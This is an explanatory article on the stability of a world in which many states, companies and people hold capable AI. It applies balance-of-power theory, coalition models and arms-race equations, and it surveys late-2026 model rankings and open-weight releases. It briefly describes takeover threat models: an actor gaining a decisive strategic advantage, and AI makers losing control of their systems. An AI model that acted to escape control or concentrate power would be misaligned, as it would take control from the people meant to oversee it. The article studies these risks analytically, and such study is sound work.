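# Stability of worlds where many actors hold capable AI

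## Who holds capable AI, and why its spread might not last

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) governance study how stable a world with many AI holders is, drawing much of their theory from international relations and economics. A holder is any state, company, group or person that can run capable AI for its own ends. As of December 2026, there are a great many holders, partly because several companies publish strong AI models that anyone can download. The central question is whether power in such a world stays divided or becomes concentrated in one actor.

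### Models and their weights

A modern AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers through training, in which the program processes enormous amounts of text and other data while an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to improve the output. Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

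No sharp line separates capable models from the rest. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, set the bar at an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual work a person can do on a computer. He judged that Claude Fable 5.2, which the American company Anthropic released in November 2026, almost meets it. But when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarised an earlier round of tests in *The Epoch Brief*. Each model had one attempt at each of eleven tasks, with no human help. The best models did well at coding and data analysis but badly at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. The freely downloadable models struggled even with the well-defined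 tasks, so the most widespread ability is still some way short of the best.

Most of the leading models are closed. The developer keeps the weights (the trained parameters) on its own machines, answers customers' requests over the internet, and can refuse a request or cut a customer off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, retrain it on other data, or train away behaviour the developer put in. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open weights from open source in the strict sense, which also includes the training data and code. Open weights come with licences, and some carry conditions. DeepSeek's models are free for nearly any use. The Chinese company Moonshot requires a separate agreement from large businesses that sell access to its Kimi K3 model, with the threshold at $20 million. Few of these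 terms have come before a court.

The missing data and code affect how long the spread can last. Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, checked sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none came with the full account of its training data that the standard definition of open source requires. People who download such a model can use and alter it, but they cannot rebuild it from scratch or easily make its successor. Old copies will stay in circulation whatever happens, but the supply of new models depends on a small number of developers continuing to publish them.

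### What running a model still requires

Running a large open model takes more than a copy of its weights. A ranking reprinted in the newsletter The Code listed Alibaba's Qwen3.8 among the leading open models in September 2026. It has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active at any one moment. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2.4 terabytes. A current data-centre chip has a few hundred gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill roughly ten chips. Those chips need power and cooling, and somebody has to know how to keep the system running.

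Most of this doesn't apply to small models. Mozilla gives the example of East African farmers who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model runs on the phone. Many users of large models rely on a hosting company for the chips, electricity and engineers. One host, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day in August 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that this was twice what OpenAI's service for developers had handled at the end of March. Hosting lets people who own no hardware use strong models, but it also brings back some of the dependence that open weights were supposed to remove. A customer whom one host turns away can still take the same model to another.

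AI hardware is concentrated. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75 percent of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters as of May 2025, and China had about 15 percent. Two actors with identical model weights may therefore still be very unequal, since one can run a single copy and the other a hundred thousand.

### The holders in December 2026

A few American companies lead. Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs competing models through the same tests and combines the results into an Intelligence Index, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second in mid-November (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). A day later, Google's newest model entered third with 61 points (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). It was Google's fourth release in seven weeks.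 Hong reported that the Anthropic and OpenAI models also held the top two places in Epoch AI's separate index in November. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a newer benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity, though they found it poor at software engineering.

First place had changed hands repeatedly that autumn:

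- On 3 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stood five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A revised version of the index, which The Code reprinted that month, had the two level at 53.
- On 30 September Google drew level with GPT-6 Astra, as Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) recorded. Google's previous model above its cheaper Flash class had scored 30.
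- On 27 October Artificial Analysis brought out a harder version of the index, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led it with 58 points to GPT-6 Astra's 57, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Gemini 4 Carbon正式发布，哈基米重回世界第一* (2026).
- On 28 October Google took the lead with 59, the subject of Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).
- By 17 November Fable 5.2 had put Anthropic back in front.

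The lead on this index went from Anthropic to Google and back in three weeks. Some of the movement came from changes in the tests, and several of the margins were a single point. The rankings also disagreed. When Artificial Analysis had Fable 5.1 ahead or level, Epoch's index had GPT-6 Astra ahead by 166 to 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. In October, Mantell and Stewart reported Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 169. Still, neither index had one company clearly ahead for the whole autumn.

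That describes only models that outsiders can test. The companies have stronger ones in private, and they choose who gets access even to finished models. Gemini 4 Carbon was open only to selected users when it took first place. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*, by the newsletter writer Ben Linford (2026), described how Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 to the public and keeps a less restricted version, Mythos 5.2, for vetted groups. A few days earlier, Linford's *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (2026) reported that a research system built on an unreleased Anthropic model had proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing. Published scores can be close even when the private models are far apart, and the private gap would matter most if somebody meant to exploit it.

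Chinese laboratories lead among open models. In the September ranking, the five strongest were all Chinese: GLM-5.3 and its smaller Flash version from Z.ai, Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The top two scored 44, while the best closed models scored 53. By 3 December, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models and was about three months behind the best closed models, by the measure used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The best American open model was Amazon's Ergo, whose weights had come out two days earlier.

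Beyond the developers, a very large number of people use AI, and a smaller number build or adapt models for purposes that no big company would serve. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that makes speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that gave them. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released everything, including the data and code. These projects are independent, but none of their models is near the frontier.

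### Poles, anarchy and takeoff

A world can have many holders of capable AI but only a few leading powers. Scholars of international relations describe a system by its polarity, the number of leading centres of power in it. A multipolar system has several, a bipolar system two and a unipolar system one. Because only the leaders count, the Cold War world was bipolar despite having well over a hundred states. Segal calls today's AI world bipolar in this sense, with the United States and China dominant. By his count, the United States had forty notable models in 2024, China fifteen and Europe three.

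Analysts disagree about whether the AI industry will stay bipolar. Chatham House, a London policy institute, thinks it could become multipolar as defence budgets rise and many governments try to depend less on foreign suppliers. It divides the AI race into three: building the most advanced models, spreading AI through the economy, and finding uses for it. It thinks China and smaller countries are better placed in the last two. Segal expects that the middle powers will never catch up if new models keep requiring huge amounts of computing power, energy and capital, and if AI begins to speed up its own development. The two disagree about how much being at the frontier matters. If good-enough AI in wide use is nearly as valuable as the best AI, many more countries can compete. Chatham House calls its projections speculative, and Segal's figures, from 2024 and 2025, are old for this field.

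A system is in anarchy when no authority above its members can enforce agreements. The word does not mean chaos. States live in anarchy, and most of the time they trade, sign treaties and keep them. But a state that suspects another of cheating has no police to call, so it ultimately relies on its own strength and that of its allies.

The AI takeoff is the period in which AI moves from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Its speed determines how much a given lead matters. Suppose one company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If the takeoff lasts ten years, the rival reaches each stage soon after the leader and can respond to whatever the leader does. If it lasts two months, the leader finishes a month before the rival starts.

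In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether a leader in AI development could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) write that an actor with such an advantage could make it permanent by stopping every other AI programme, through threats or force. They found experts divided. Some expect the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to overpower everyone else. Others expect AI to replace a great deal of human work without giving anyone such an advantage. A third group agrees with the first that AI will be that powerful, but expects its makers to lose control of it, in which case no human actor wins.

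### Whether the spread sustains itself

A wide spread of capable AI might sustain itself, or it might contain forces that end it. It could last if imitators stay close behind the leader, holders can defend themselves with the same tools that others would use to attack them, and weaker actors join together against any that grow too strong. In that case no one would need to plan or police the division of power.

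There are three main routes by which a single winner could nonetheless come out of a world of many:

- Easy attack. If attacking costs much less than defending, a holder with a modest advantage can disable its rivals before they respond.
- Compounding leads. If AI does the research that produces better AI, whoever is slightly ahead may improve faster than everyone else and pull further away.
- Coalitions. Several holders may combine, defeat or outgrow the rest, and then keep the gains for themselves.

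The routes can also combine, for instance when a coalition pools its computing power and gains a compounding lead that no member could have gained alone. Power may also concentrate only partially, leaving two or three actors that none of the others can challenge.

### Two levels of balance

Discussions of the subject often conflate the balance of power among states with the balance inside a state, among its government, companies, organised groups and citizens. Either can hold while the other fails. Ten equally strong countries could each be controlled by a single ruler or company, which would make the world multipolar but leave nearly everyone in it powerless. Or one country could dominate all the others and still have rival companies, working courts and free elections at home. The argument that millions of citizens with their own models could resist a tyrant is about the balance inside a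 state. Even if it is right, the same state might not be able to hold off a stronger neighbour.

The levels also work by different rules. States exist in anarchy, with no government above them, but a working state has a government that can enforce contracts, break up a monopoly or arrest the members of a dangerous group. A theory about how states behave under anarchy therefore needs further argument before it can be applied to companies and citizens. It applies better where a company has grown beyond its government's reach. Segal sees some movement in that direction in the United States, where private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, against roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025. The leading laboratories there also understand their systems better than the regulators do. He adds that such firms could cut weaker states off from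 models or computing power in a dispute over tax or regulation.

Governments also have power over AI companies. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, while American forces were using the company's Claude model in operations in Iran. According to Segal, there is little question that the Communist Party commands the companies in China.

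Power struggles between states and within them can affect each other. Amadori and colleagues point out that a state that won an AI race might not be able to keep its internal order stable. Saying "the United States wins" or "China wins" would then leave open who inside the winning country controlled the AI.

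## What it means for a world of many AI holders to be stable

Two people who ask whether a world of many AI holders is stable may be asking different questions. One may want to know whether every holder will survive, the other whether there will be a war. At least five meanings are in use, and a single event can break some of them and leave the rest intact:

- System stability: every member of the system survives.
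- Resource stability: the division of resources among the members does not change.
- Absence of major war.
- Return to balance: after a shock, the system moves back towards where it was.
- Survival of pluralism: decades later there are still several independent centres of power.

### Survival and resources

The terms system stability and resource stability come from Niou, Ordeshook and Rose (1989), who used game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) to study states under anarchy. According to the chapter *Basic elements of a model and definitions of stability*, the only fixed rule in their model is that any player can overcome a weaker one.

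Their definitions are stricter than the short versions above. A system is stable only if no state faces any possibility of losing its sovereignty. *Balance of Power and System Stability* describes this as each state being able to guarantee its own existence. Ten years without a conquest don't prove that a system is stable, because the weaker members may just have been lucky.

Resource stability also requires that each state can keep what it has. Conquest and extortion break it, but Niou and colleagues make one exception, for changes that come from some economies growing faster than others. This exception matters for AI, where growth could be very unequal.

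A state can lose resources and still survive. France lost Alsace and part of Lorraine to Germany in 1871 and remained a great power.

### War, and the number of powers

Deutsch and Singer's *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964) defines a system's stability as the probability that it keeps its essential characteristics, that no single nation becomes dominant, that most members survive, and that large-scale war does not occur. The reading notes *deutsch and singer multiple power* (2008) reproduce this definition. For a single country, the paper defines stability as the probability that the country stays independent and keeps its territory without a significant risk of having to fight for survival.

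For a system to be stable, Deutsch and Singer (1964) required only that most members survive, whereas Niou and colleagues required that all of them survive. A system of five that loses its weakest member could therefore meet the first requirement but not the second.

In the same year, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz published *The Stability of a Bipolar World*. Waltz thought two powers were more stable than many, while Deutsch and Singer thought the reverse. They disagreed partly over what to measure. Waltz looked at how long a system lasts and how peacefully it adjusts. He saw the recurring crises of the Cold War as evidence that the two superpowers were keeping each other in check. Deutsch and Singer focused more on how likely any given pair of countries is to drift towards armed conflict. A system that went forty years with a crisis every year but no great war would seem stable by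 Waltz's measure and less stable by theirs.

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz dropped peace from the definition. He called a system stable if it remained anarchic and the number of great powers did not change much. By that standard, the European system of several great powers was stable for about three centuries, despite its wars.

Whether a system counts as stable also depends on the time horizon. Deutsch and Singer thought that even multipolar systems destroy themselves in the long run, though they expected tight two-bloc systems to do worse over both short and long periods. The same system could be stable over the next ten years but not over the next hundred. In *Stabilność systemu międzynarodowego*, a Polish survey of this literature, Krzyżanowska-Skowronek (2020) traces many of the contradictory conclusions to the theorists' starting assumptions and oversimplified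 models.

### Return to balance

Krzyżanowska-Skowronek credits Lewis Fry Richardson, who modelled arms races in the 1930s, with the first definition of stability for the social sciences. Richardson's idea came from physics and biology: a system is stable if it returns to equilibrium after a disturbance. Let x and y be the amounts of arms that two hostile countries hold. They change over time as follows:

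dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h

Each country arms faster the more arms its rival has, and slower the more it already has, because arms are expensive. The constants k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to its rival, α and β measure how strongly expense restrains it, and g and h represent standing grievances. The system returns to balance if αβ is greater than kl, meaning that expense has a stronger effect than fear of the rival.

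Suppose k and l are 1, α and β are 2, and g and h are 10. When each side has 10 units of arms, the terms cancel (10 − 20 + 10 = 0) and neither side builds more. If a scare pushes both to 14 units, the rate of change becomes 14 − 28 + 10 = −4, so both arsenals shrink back towards 10. If k and l are 3 instead, the rate at 14 units is 42 − 28 + 10 = 24, and both sides keep arming without limit.

The same equations could crudely describe two AI developers' spending on training, with each reacting to the other's progress. Krzyżanowska-Skowronek reports that Richardson's model fitted the course of the First World War and some European rivalries well but did not fit many other trends. The model has few variables and assumes people behave rather mechanically. The balance it returns to can also be very unequal if one side has larger grievances or lower costs.

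Arthur Burns (1968), quoted by Niou and colleagues, summarised traditional balance-of-power theory as the view that politics among more than two powers tends towards a stable equilibrium, which only outside changes can upset. In AI, it's hard to say what counts as an outside change, because the competitors themselves build the new models that upset the ranking, and they do so partly because they are competing.

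### Five holders and three events

Suppose five holders have all the computing power in the world. A has 30 percent, B 25, C 20, D 15 and E 10. Consider three separate futures.

In the first case, A goes to war with D and takes 10 of its 15 percentage points, leaving A with 40 percent and D with 5. In the second, B and C agree to merge into one holder with 45 percent. In the third, nobody fights or merges, but A's computing power grows by 50 percent a year and everyone else's by 20 percent. A has more than half of the total after about four years and 80 percent after ten, when E has less than 3 percent.

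| Meaning | War | Merger | Slow divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| System stability | Holds: all five survive | Breaks: five holders become four | Holds |
| Resource stability | Breaks | Breaks | Holds with the exception for growth, breaks without it |
| Absence of major war | Breaks | Holds | Holds |
| Return to balance | Breaks, unless A has to give the gains back | Breaks, unless the merger comes apart | Breaks: the gap widens every year |
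| Survival of pluralism | Holds so far | Holds so far | Breaks |

Some of these scores are debatable. D survives the war but comes close to losing everything, so the war also fails the strict definition of system stability, which requires that no member be at risk. The merger fails on system stability even though C wanted it. Niou and colleagues wrote their definition for states, which seldom dissolve themselves voluntarily, whereas companies often merge. Deutsch and Singer would probably count the merger as stable, because most members survive and 45 percent is short of dominance.

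The slow divergence does best on the traditional tests but leaves power the most concentrated. There are no wars or conquests in the ten years, and even the slow growers end with six times the computing power they started with. By the end, though, A could probably defeat the other four together.

### Hierarchy and amorphy

The slow divergence ends with one dominant holder, but a divided world can also end with no holders. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995) describes two ways anarchy can end. It can turn into hierarchy, where one actor rules, or dissolve into what Hirshleifer called amorphy, where nobody holds resources and participants use what they find as they move. Hirshleifer's example is fish in the open sea, which don't defend territories because their food moves around. Anarchy lies between hierarchy and amorphy, with each participant defending what it holds. It lasts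 only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and everyone has enough income to survive.

Amorphy need not be violent. *The Origins of Governments* (Baker, Bulte and Weisdorf, 2006) applies the term to mobile hunter-gatherers, who stored nothing and so had little for anyone to steal. Farmers stored crops, which attracted raiders.

Holdings can also disappear in a much worse way in their model, through theft. People choose between producing and raiding, and a parameter θ measures how easy it is to steal. At θ = 0 no one raids, which they equate with amorphy. The ratio of raiders to producers is θ/(1 − 2θ). At 0.25 there is one raider for every two producers and, if land is plentiful, income per person is half what it would be without theft. At 0.4 there are two raiders for every producer and income falls to a fifth. At 0.5 everyone would rather raid, so no one produces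 anything to steal.

Widespread AI could lead to either condition. Already, no one can keep published model weights for themselves, although copying them takes nothing from the original owner. The chips that run them are as easy to guard as any other machinery. For a full collapse, computing power, money and data would also have to become impossible to protect. If AI made attacks so easy that no one could keep a data centre running or a bank account safe, people would stop investing in either. That would be closer to Baker and colleagues' world of raiders than to Hirshleifer's example of fish.

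Fear of that collapse can also produce hierarchy. In Baker and colleagues' model, people can accept a king who organises defence and taxes them for it. With plentiful land, they prefer the king once θ passes about 0.38. At 0.4, the king makes everyone spend 63 percent of their time on defence and takes 37 percent of what they produce in the remaining time. This leaves them with 23 percent of what they would have in a world without theft, compared with 20 percent without the king, so they are slightly better off even under a greedy ruler. The AI equivalent would be a public so tired of attacks that it lets its government take control of all capable models. However, the model assumes that people choose the king freely, and it leaves out how they might remove him.

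### What counts as a member

Every score in the table depends on treating A to E as the members. Three states that each held a third of the world's computing power would count as perfectly balanced, even if each had a single ruler who controlled everything in it.

The choice of unit also affects whether the present counts as multipolar. The top three companies on Artificial Analysis' index in mid-November 2026 were all American, so the top was multipolar by company but not by country. If the American government merged the three into a national programme, the number of leading companies would fall to one and the number of leading countries would stay the same, though another government might find the merged programme much more threatening.

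For most purposes it makes sense to score states and companies separately and not average the results, because a strong balance among states can't make up for the lack of one among companies, or the reverse.

### What to watch

The number of independent frontier developers is the most direct indicator of system stability, but the count depends on how the frontier is defined. If a developer must be within three months of the best model to qualify, a healthy company can drop off the list by falling slightly further behind. A developer can also be nominally independent while renting all its chips from a competitor. New entrants can hide the loss of existing developers, since the count can stay at five from one year to the next even if two of the companies have been replaced.

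The obvious measure of resource stability is each holder's share of computing power. Dividing 1 by the sum of the squared shares gives an effective number of holders. The five holders above start with an effective number of 4.4. The war reduces it to 3.6 and the merger to 3.1. After ten years of slow divergence it is 1.5, even though all five holders remain. But computing power is only one input to AI. A holder with better training methods can do more with fewer chips, and a large share may be rented out or used for work unrelated to AI.

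Peace is weak evidence that the risk of war is low. If the chance of a major war were 5 percent every year, there would still be a 60 percent chance of ten years without one. Peace can also mean that one side has become so strong that nobody dares to resist it.

Changes of leader are a rough sign of a return to balance. First place on Artificial Analysis' index changed hands so often in the autumn of 2026 that no company's advantage can have lasted long. But the same few companies can keep swapping places while everyone else falls further behind. The index also leaves out private models, so if a company stopped releasing its best work, its rivals would appear to be catching up just as it pulled away. How long rivals take to match each new model is probably more informative than how often the leader changes, but that measure also leaves out private models.

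No one can observe now whether pluralism will survive for decades. The best available proxy may be the number of groups that could train a strong model from scratch if current developers stopped publishing theirs. Download counts greatly overstate this number, because everyone who downloads a model still depends on its developer for the next version.

### Stable and good

A stable world can be a terrible one. A world in which three dictators divide up all the AI, never fight and never lose power would pass all five tests. So would a system in which the strong members live in peace by jointly exploiting people who don't count as members.

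Some theorists regard domination as a source of stability. In hegemonic stability theory, which the economic historian Charles Kindleberger and the political scientist Robert Gilpin helped to develop, the leading state keeps order. Gilpin thought it could do so more easily the further ahead it was. Deutsch and Singer would count the same dominance as a failure of stability. Krzyżanowska-Skowronek notes that the theory leaves out the burdens on weaker countries, and that order in the system as a whole sometimes brings disorder to particular regions. Isabelle Grunberg thought the theory did more to justify the conduct of the strongest powers than to explain it.

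Peace can also rest on fear. Raymond Aron, a French theorist of the nuclear age, thought mutual deterrence could keep the peace when neither side had anything to gain by attacking, but he did not rule out that it would end in war. People living under such a peace have good reason to want to replace it, but doing so might require a period of less stability.

Deutsch and Singer saw a multipolar world mainly as a way to gain time. They hoped that moving away from two blocs would give humanity a chance to find a more dependable basis for world order. They wanted more independent powers without more nuclear-armed countries, and their hope depended on somebody being able to slow or control the spread of nuclear weapons.

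## Whether weaker actors combine against the strongest

The usual reason for expecting a world of many powers to last is that the weaker ones will join forces against any power that threatens to dominate them. Balance-of-power theory makes this claim about states in general. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) uses the political scientist Jack Levy's statement of the theory, which says that no state comes to dominate a system of several states, because the other leading states see the threat and act against it.

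### From anarchy to alliances

Waltz gave the theory its standard modern form in *Theory of International Politics*. He started from anarchy, in which nobody will reliably rescue a state under attack. Every state therefore has to look after its own survival, which depends on how strong it is compared with the others. A state that becomes much stronger than the rest could conquer them. It may not want to, but its neighbours can't be sure of that, and its next government may think differently. The neighbours therefore build up their own strength, which Waltz called internal balancing, or form alliances, which he called external balancing. Internal balancing includes copying whatever made the leader strong, from its weapons to its tax system. If enough states respond, the leader can't win. This doesn't require any state to value balance for its own sake, and each might be glad to dominate the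 others if it could.

Kaufman and colleagues use "balancing" only for actions that a state takes to check a potential dominant power. If a small country that fears its neighbour buys AI from the strongest supplier in the world, it narrows the gap with its neighbour but also adds to the supplier's revenue and influence. On their definition this is bandwagoning, which means joining the stronger side. Other scholars use a looser term, "soft balancing", for states that obstruct a leader by diplomatic means alone. Critics reply that such obstruction is ordinary diplomatic friction.

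### A model of who survives

In the late 1980s Niou and Ordeshook, partly with Rose, worked out when combining against the strongest would protect everyone. In their basic model, each actor holds some amount of a single resource, which also measures its strength. A coalition wins if its members hold more than half of the total. Fighting uses up none of the resource, and the winners divide what the losers had. Each actor wants as much as it can get but puts its own survival first, so it looks ahead and won't join an attack that would leave it as the next victim.

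The results depend on the idea of a minimal winning coalition, which is a coalition that wins but would stop winning if any one member left. A member is essential if at least one minimal winning coalition includes it. The conditions for the two kinds of stability are then:

- System stability: every member is essential.
- Resource stability: one member holds exactly half of all the resources.

Three examples show how the first condition works.

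| Shares (percent) | Minimal winning coalitions | Who is essential |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 35, 25 | 40 + 35, 40 + 25, 35 + 25 | Everyone |
| 60, 25, 15 | 60 alone | Only the largest |
| 40, 30, 25, 5 | 40 + 30, 40 + 25, 30 + 25 | Everyone except the smallest |

In the first system, suppose the holders of 40 and 35 threaten the holder of 25. If they eliminate it, only those two will remain, and whichever has more than half can then eliminate the other. The only division both can accept is 50–50, which gives the largest member a gain of 10. The threatened member can match that by transferring 10 to the largest member immediately. The shares become 50, 35 and 15, and then stop changing. The two smaller members together only equal the largest, so they can't defeat it. Neither will help the largest against the other, because any further gain would take the largest past half and leave its helper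 defenceless. The weakest member survives but loses two fifths of its original share.

In the second system, it is too late for the two smaller members to stop the largest by combining, because they hold 40 percent between them and lose to it whatever they do.

The smallest member of the third system has nothing useful to offer. Even if it gives all 5 percent to the largest member, that member has only 45 percent. No coalition needs the smallest member to win, and any two of the others can divide its 5 percent without changing the balance among the remaining three. The member with 25 percent, however, is as essential as the one with 40.

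This version of the model did not specify how members hold each other to their deals. In *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1990) rebuilt it as a sequence of moves with nobody to enforce agreements, and concluded that in at least one world anarchy by itself produces stability. Their working paper, *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (1990), compares that world to the frictionless planes used in introductory physics. Their result shows that balancing can protect everyone, but does not establish that it usually will.

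In *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* (1986), Wagner found that systems of two to five members can all be stable even when total resources are fixed. He also found that conflict promotes stability. When one member's gain has to be another's loss, every other member has a reason to stop the leader from growing. That reason is weaker if the leader's growth also benefits them. A company that pulls ahead in AI while selling useful models to everyone may meet less resistance than a state that pulls ahead by taking territory.

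Real people might not play as the theorems require. *Balance of Power and System Stability*, by the political scientist Douglas Van Belle, describes a seven-player simulation of power politics that people played over the internet. The players faced a more complicated and less certain situation than the formal models allow for. Online play allowed a very large number of runs, so Van Belle could compare the distribution of power with the number of players left at the end. His follow-up, *Regime change and system stability* (2000), used the same kind of simulation and found that regime changes increased the threats to players' survival, even though he had designed the simulation to isolate the effects of the international system. Formal models that treat each member as a single mind with fixed aims leave out such changes. A new government, or a boardroom coup at an AI company, could upset a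 balance that looks secure when judged by shares of computing power.

### Ten thousand small holders

Most holders of capable AI are in a worse position than the member with 5 percent. Suppose three large holders each have 30 percent of the world's AI strength, and 10,000 small holders share the remaining 10 percent. Any two large holders can win with their combined 60 percent, but one large holder would have only 40 percent even if every small holder joined it. No minimal winning coalition includes a small holder, so none of the small holders is protected in this model.

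If two large holders instead have 45 percent each, either can win with the help of 5,001 small holders, but would have exactly half, one short of victory, if one of those small holders dropped out. All 10,000 small holders are now essential, although none has become stronger. Splitting power among more large actors can therefore be worse for all the smaller ones.

I would not put much weight on this protection, a small holder might reasonably think, and it would be right.

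A large holder that needs 5,001 allies out of 10,000 doesn't need any particular one, so it can abandon or exploit a few and recruit others in their place. The small holders would do better to bargain as a bloc with their whole 10 percent, but organising 10,000 members is hard, and stopping some of them from making separate deals is harder.

In another way, the model overstates the danger to weak actors. Most countries are inessential by this arithmetic, yet the great powers have not conquered them. Fighting uses up no resources in the model, whereas real conquerors have to pay for the war and then govern people who don't want them. Kaufman and colleagues note that people attached to a local identity resist imperial control more fiercely, and that nationalism and the norm of self-determination helped break up Europe's colonial empires. Small AI holders have less of this protection, because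 few people would fight for a software company's independence and a hosting firm can cut off a customer without occupying territory. Inside a working state, a small holder's best protection is probably the law, which the model leaves out.

### The historical record

Most of the evidence for balance-of-power theory came from modern Europe. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examined eight cases from other places and periods, covering more than 2,000 years, and found no general tendency towards balance. The cases in the companion book by Kaufman and colleagues include Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. Repeatedly, one power came to dominate the others. In China, for example, Qin conquered the last of the other Warring States in 221 BCE.

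How much this damages the theory depends partly on definitions. Kaufman and colleagues class a system as hierarchical if one power dominates most of it, so Rome qualifies even though it bordered the Parthian Empire. They define hegemony as effective control over another state's foreign policy, which a state can lose without ceasing to exist. Ming China had a form of overlordship over Korea, for example, but Korea kept its own kings. Some of these hegemonies would therefore pass a test that required only that every member survive, but they still count against the claim that other states stop the strongest from dominating.

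European history fits the theory better. In a 2005 study of Europe from 1495 to 1999, Jack Levy and William Thompson found that the great powers tended to form coalitions against a very strong leading land power. But in *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010), they report that coalitions against the leading sea power became fewer and smaller as power became more concentrated in the global maritime system, and that states allied with the leading sea power more often than against it. They explain this by arguing that sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory, so others find them less threatening.

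An AI leader could resemble either a sea power or a land power. A company or country that makes its money by selling access to its models is something like a sea power, and customers who profit from the arrangement have little reason to form a coalition against it. If the same leader seemed close to a decisive strategic advantage, it would threaten everyone's independence, as a conquering land power does. But it might look like a sea power until shortly before it had that advantage.

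States may balance mainly by building up their own strength rather than through alliances. *Balancing in Neorealism* (Parent and Rosato, 2015) found that over the past two centuries great powers typically avoided balancing through alliances but consistently armed and copied their rivals' military advances. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2005 study, since coalitions can be rare in most years and still form when one state becomes exceptionally strong. For AI, the finding suggests that rivals will respond to a leader mainly by building data centres and training their own models. The United States, China and a few large companies can do this. Someone who runs a downloaded model on a rented chip can't do it on any serious scale, and so needs allies to balance against the leader.

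Europe also had help from outside. The historian Ludwig Dehio pointed out that new powers on the edge of the system, above all Russia and the United States, repeatedly intervened against whichever state was dominating the centre. A worldwide contest over AI has no outside powers, so new entrants would have to come from within, for instance from a country or company that had previously stayed out of frontier development.

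Overall, the evidence is against any law of balance. Daniel Nexon, discussing his own review essay in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (Duck of Minerva, 2009), concluded that the stronger versions of the theory are inconsistent with the evidence, though there is a case for a weak version that separates what states do from how the system turns out. States often try to balance, but they may do it too late or too weakly to succeed.

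### Why the others fail to combine

A state that helps to stop a would-be conqueror benefits everyone the conqueror threatens, including those who do nothing. Suppose ten actors would each lose 10 units if a leader came to dominate them, and they could prevent this by contributing 3 units each. Together they would give up 30 units to save 100. But if each contribution reduces the chance of domination by 10 percentage points, an actor that contributes 3 units saves itself only 1 on average, so none of them has a selfish reason to contribute. An actor that stood to lose more than 30 units would gain by contributing whatever the others did. This is one reason to expect the largest of the threatened actors to do most of the balancing.

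Whether a state opposes the leader also depends on its location and strength. The leader's neighbours are its most likely victims, and they can often defend themselves with fairly few resources, while distant states can wait for the neighbours to resist. Very weak states tend to hide or submit, because their contribution would hardly change the result.

Some states join the stronger side for a share of the winnings. Schweller (1994) argued in *Bandwagoning for Profit* that theorists had paid too much attention to states that only want security. States balance to protect what they have, but a state unhappy with its share may see a rising power as an opportunity. Victoria Hui, who studied ancient China, stresses that expansionist states can break up opposing coalitions by offering some members a separate deal. They can also divide an enemy state from within by bribing its officials or playing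 its factions against each other.

Threatened states also make mistakes. They may not agree on which power is the danger, particularly if several are rising at once. A coalition against an old hegemon can clear the way for a new one. A state may sensibly join a strong but distant power against a weaker neighbour, then find that it has helped that power defeat its most serious rival. Internal balancing is also difficult, because reforms that would make a state stronger usually hurt somebody important inside it, whose resistance may delay them until it is too late.

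### Two powers or many

The dispute over polarity is partly about these mistakes. Waltz thought a world of two superpowers was safer because each knows who its main opponent is, watches it constantly, and relies on its own strength more than on its allies. With five powers, each has to guess which side the others will take and can hope that somebody else will deal with the danger.

Deutsch and Singer expected wars to become less frequent and less intense as a system moved from two powers to many. Much of their argument is that each power would have less attention for any one rival, so a quarrel between them would be less likely to grow into a war. In a system of n powers, each can give any other, on average, only 1/(n − 1) of its attention. That is all of its attention with two powers, a quarter with five and a ninth with ten.

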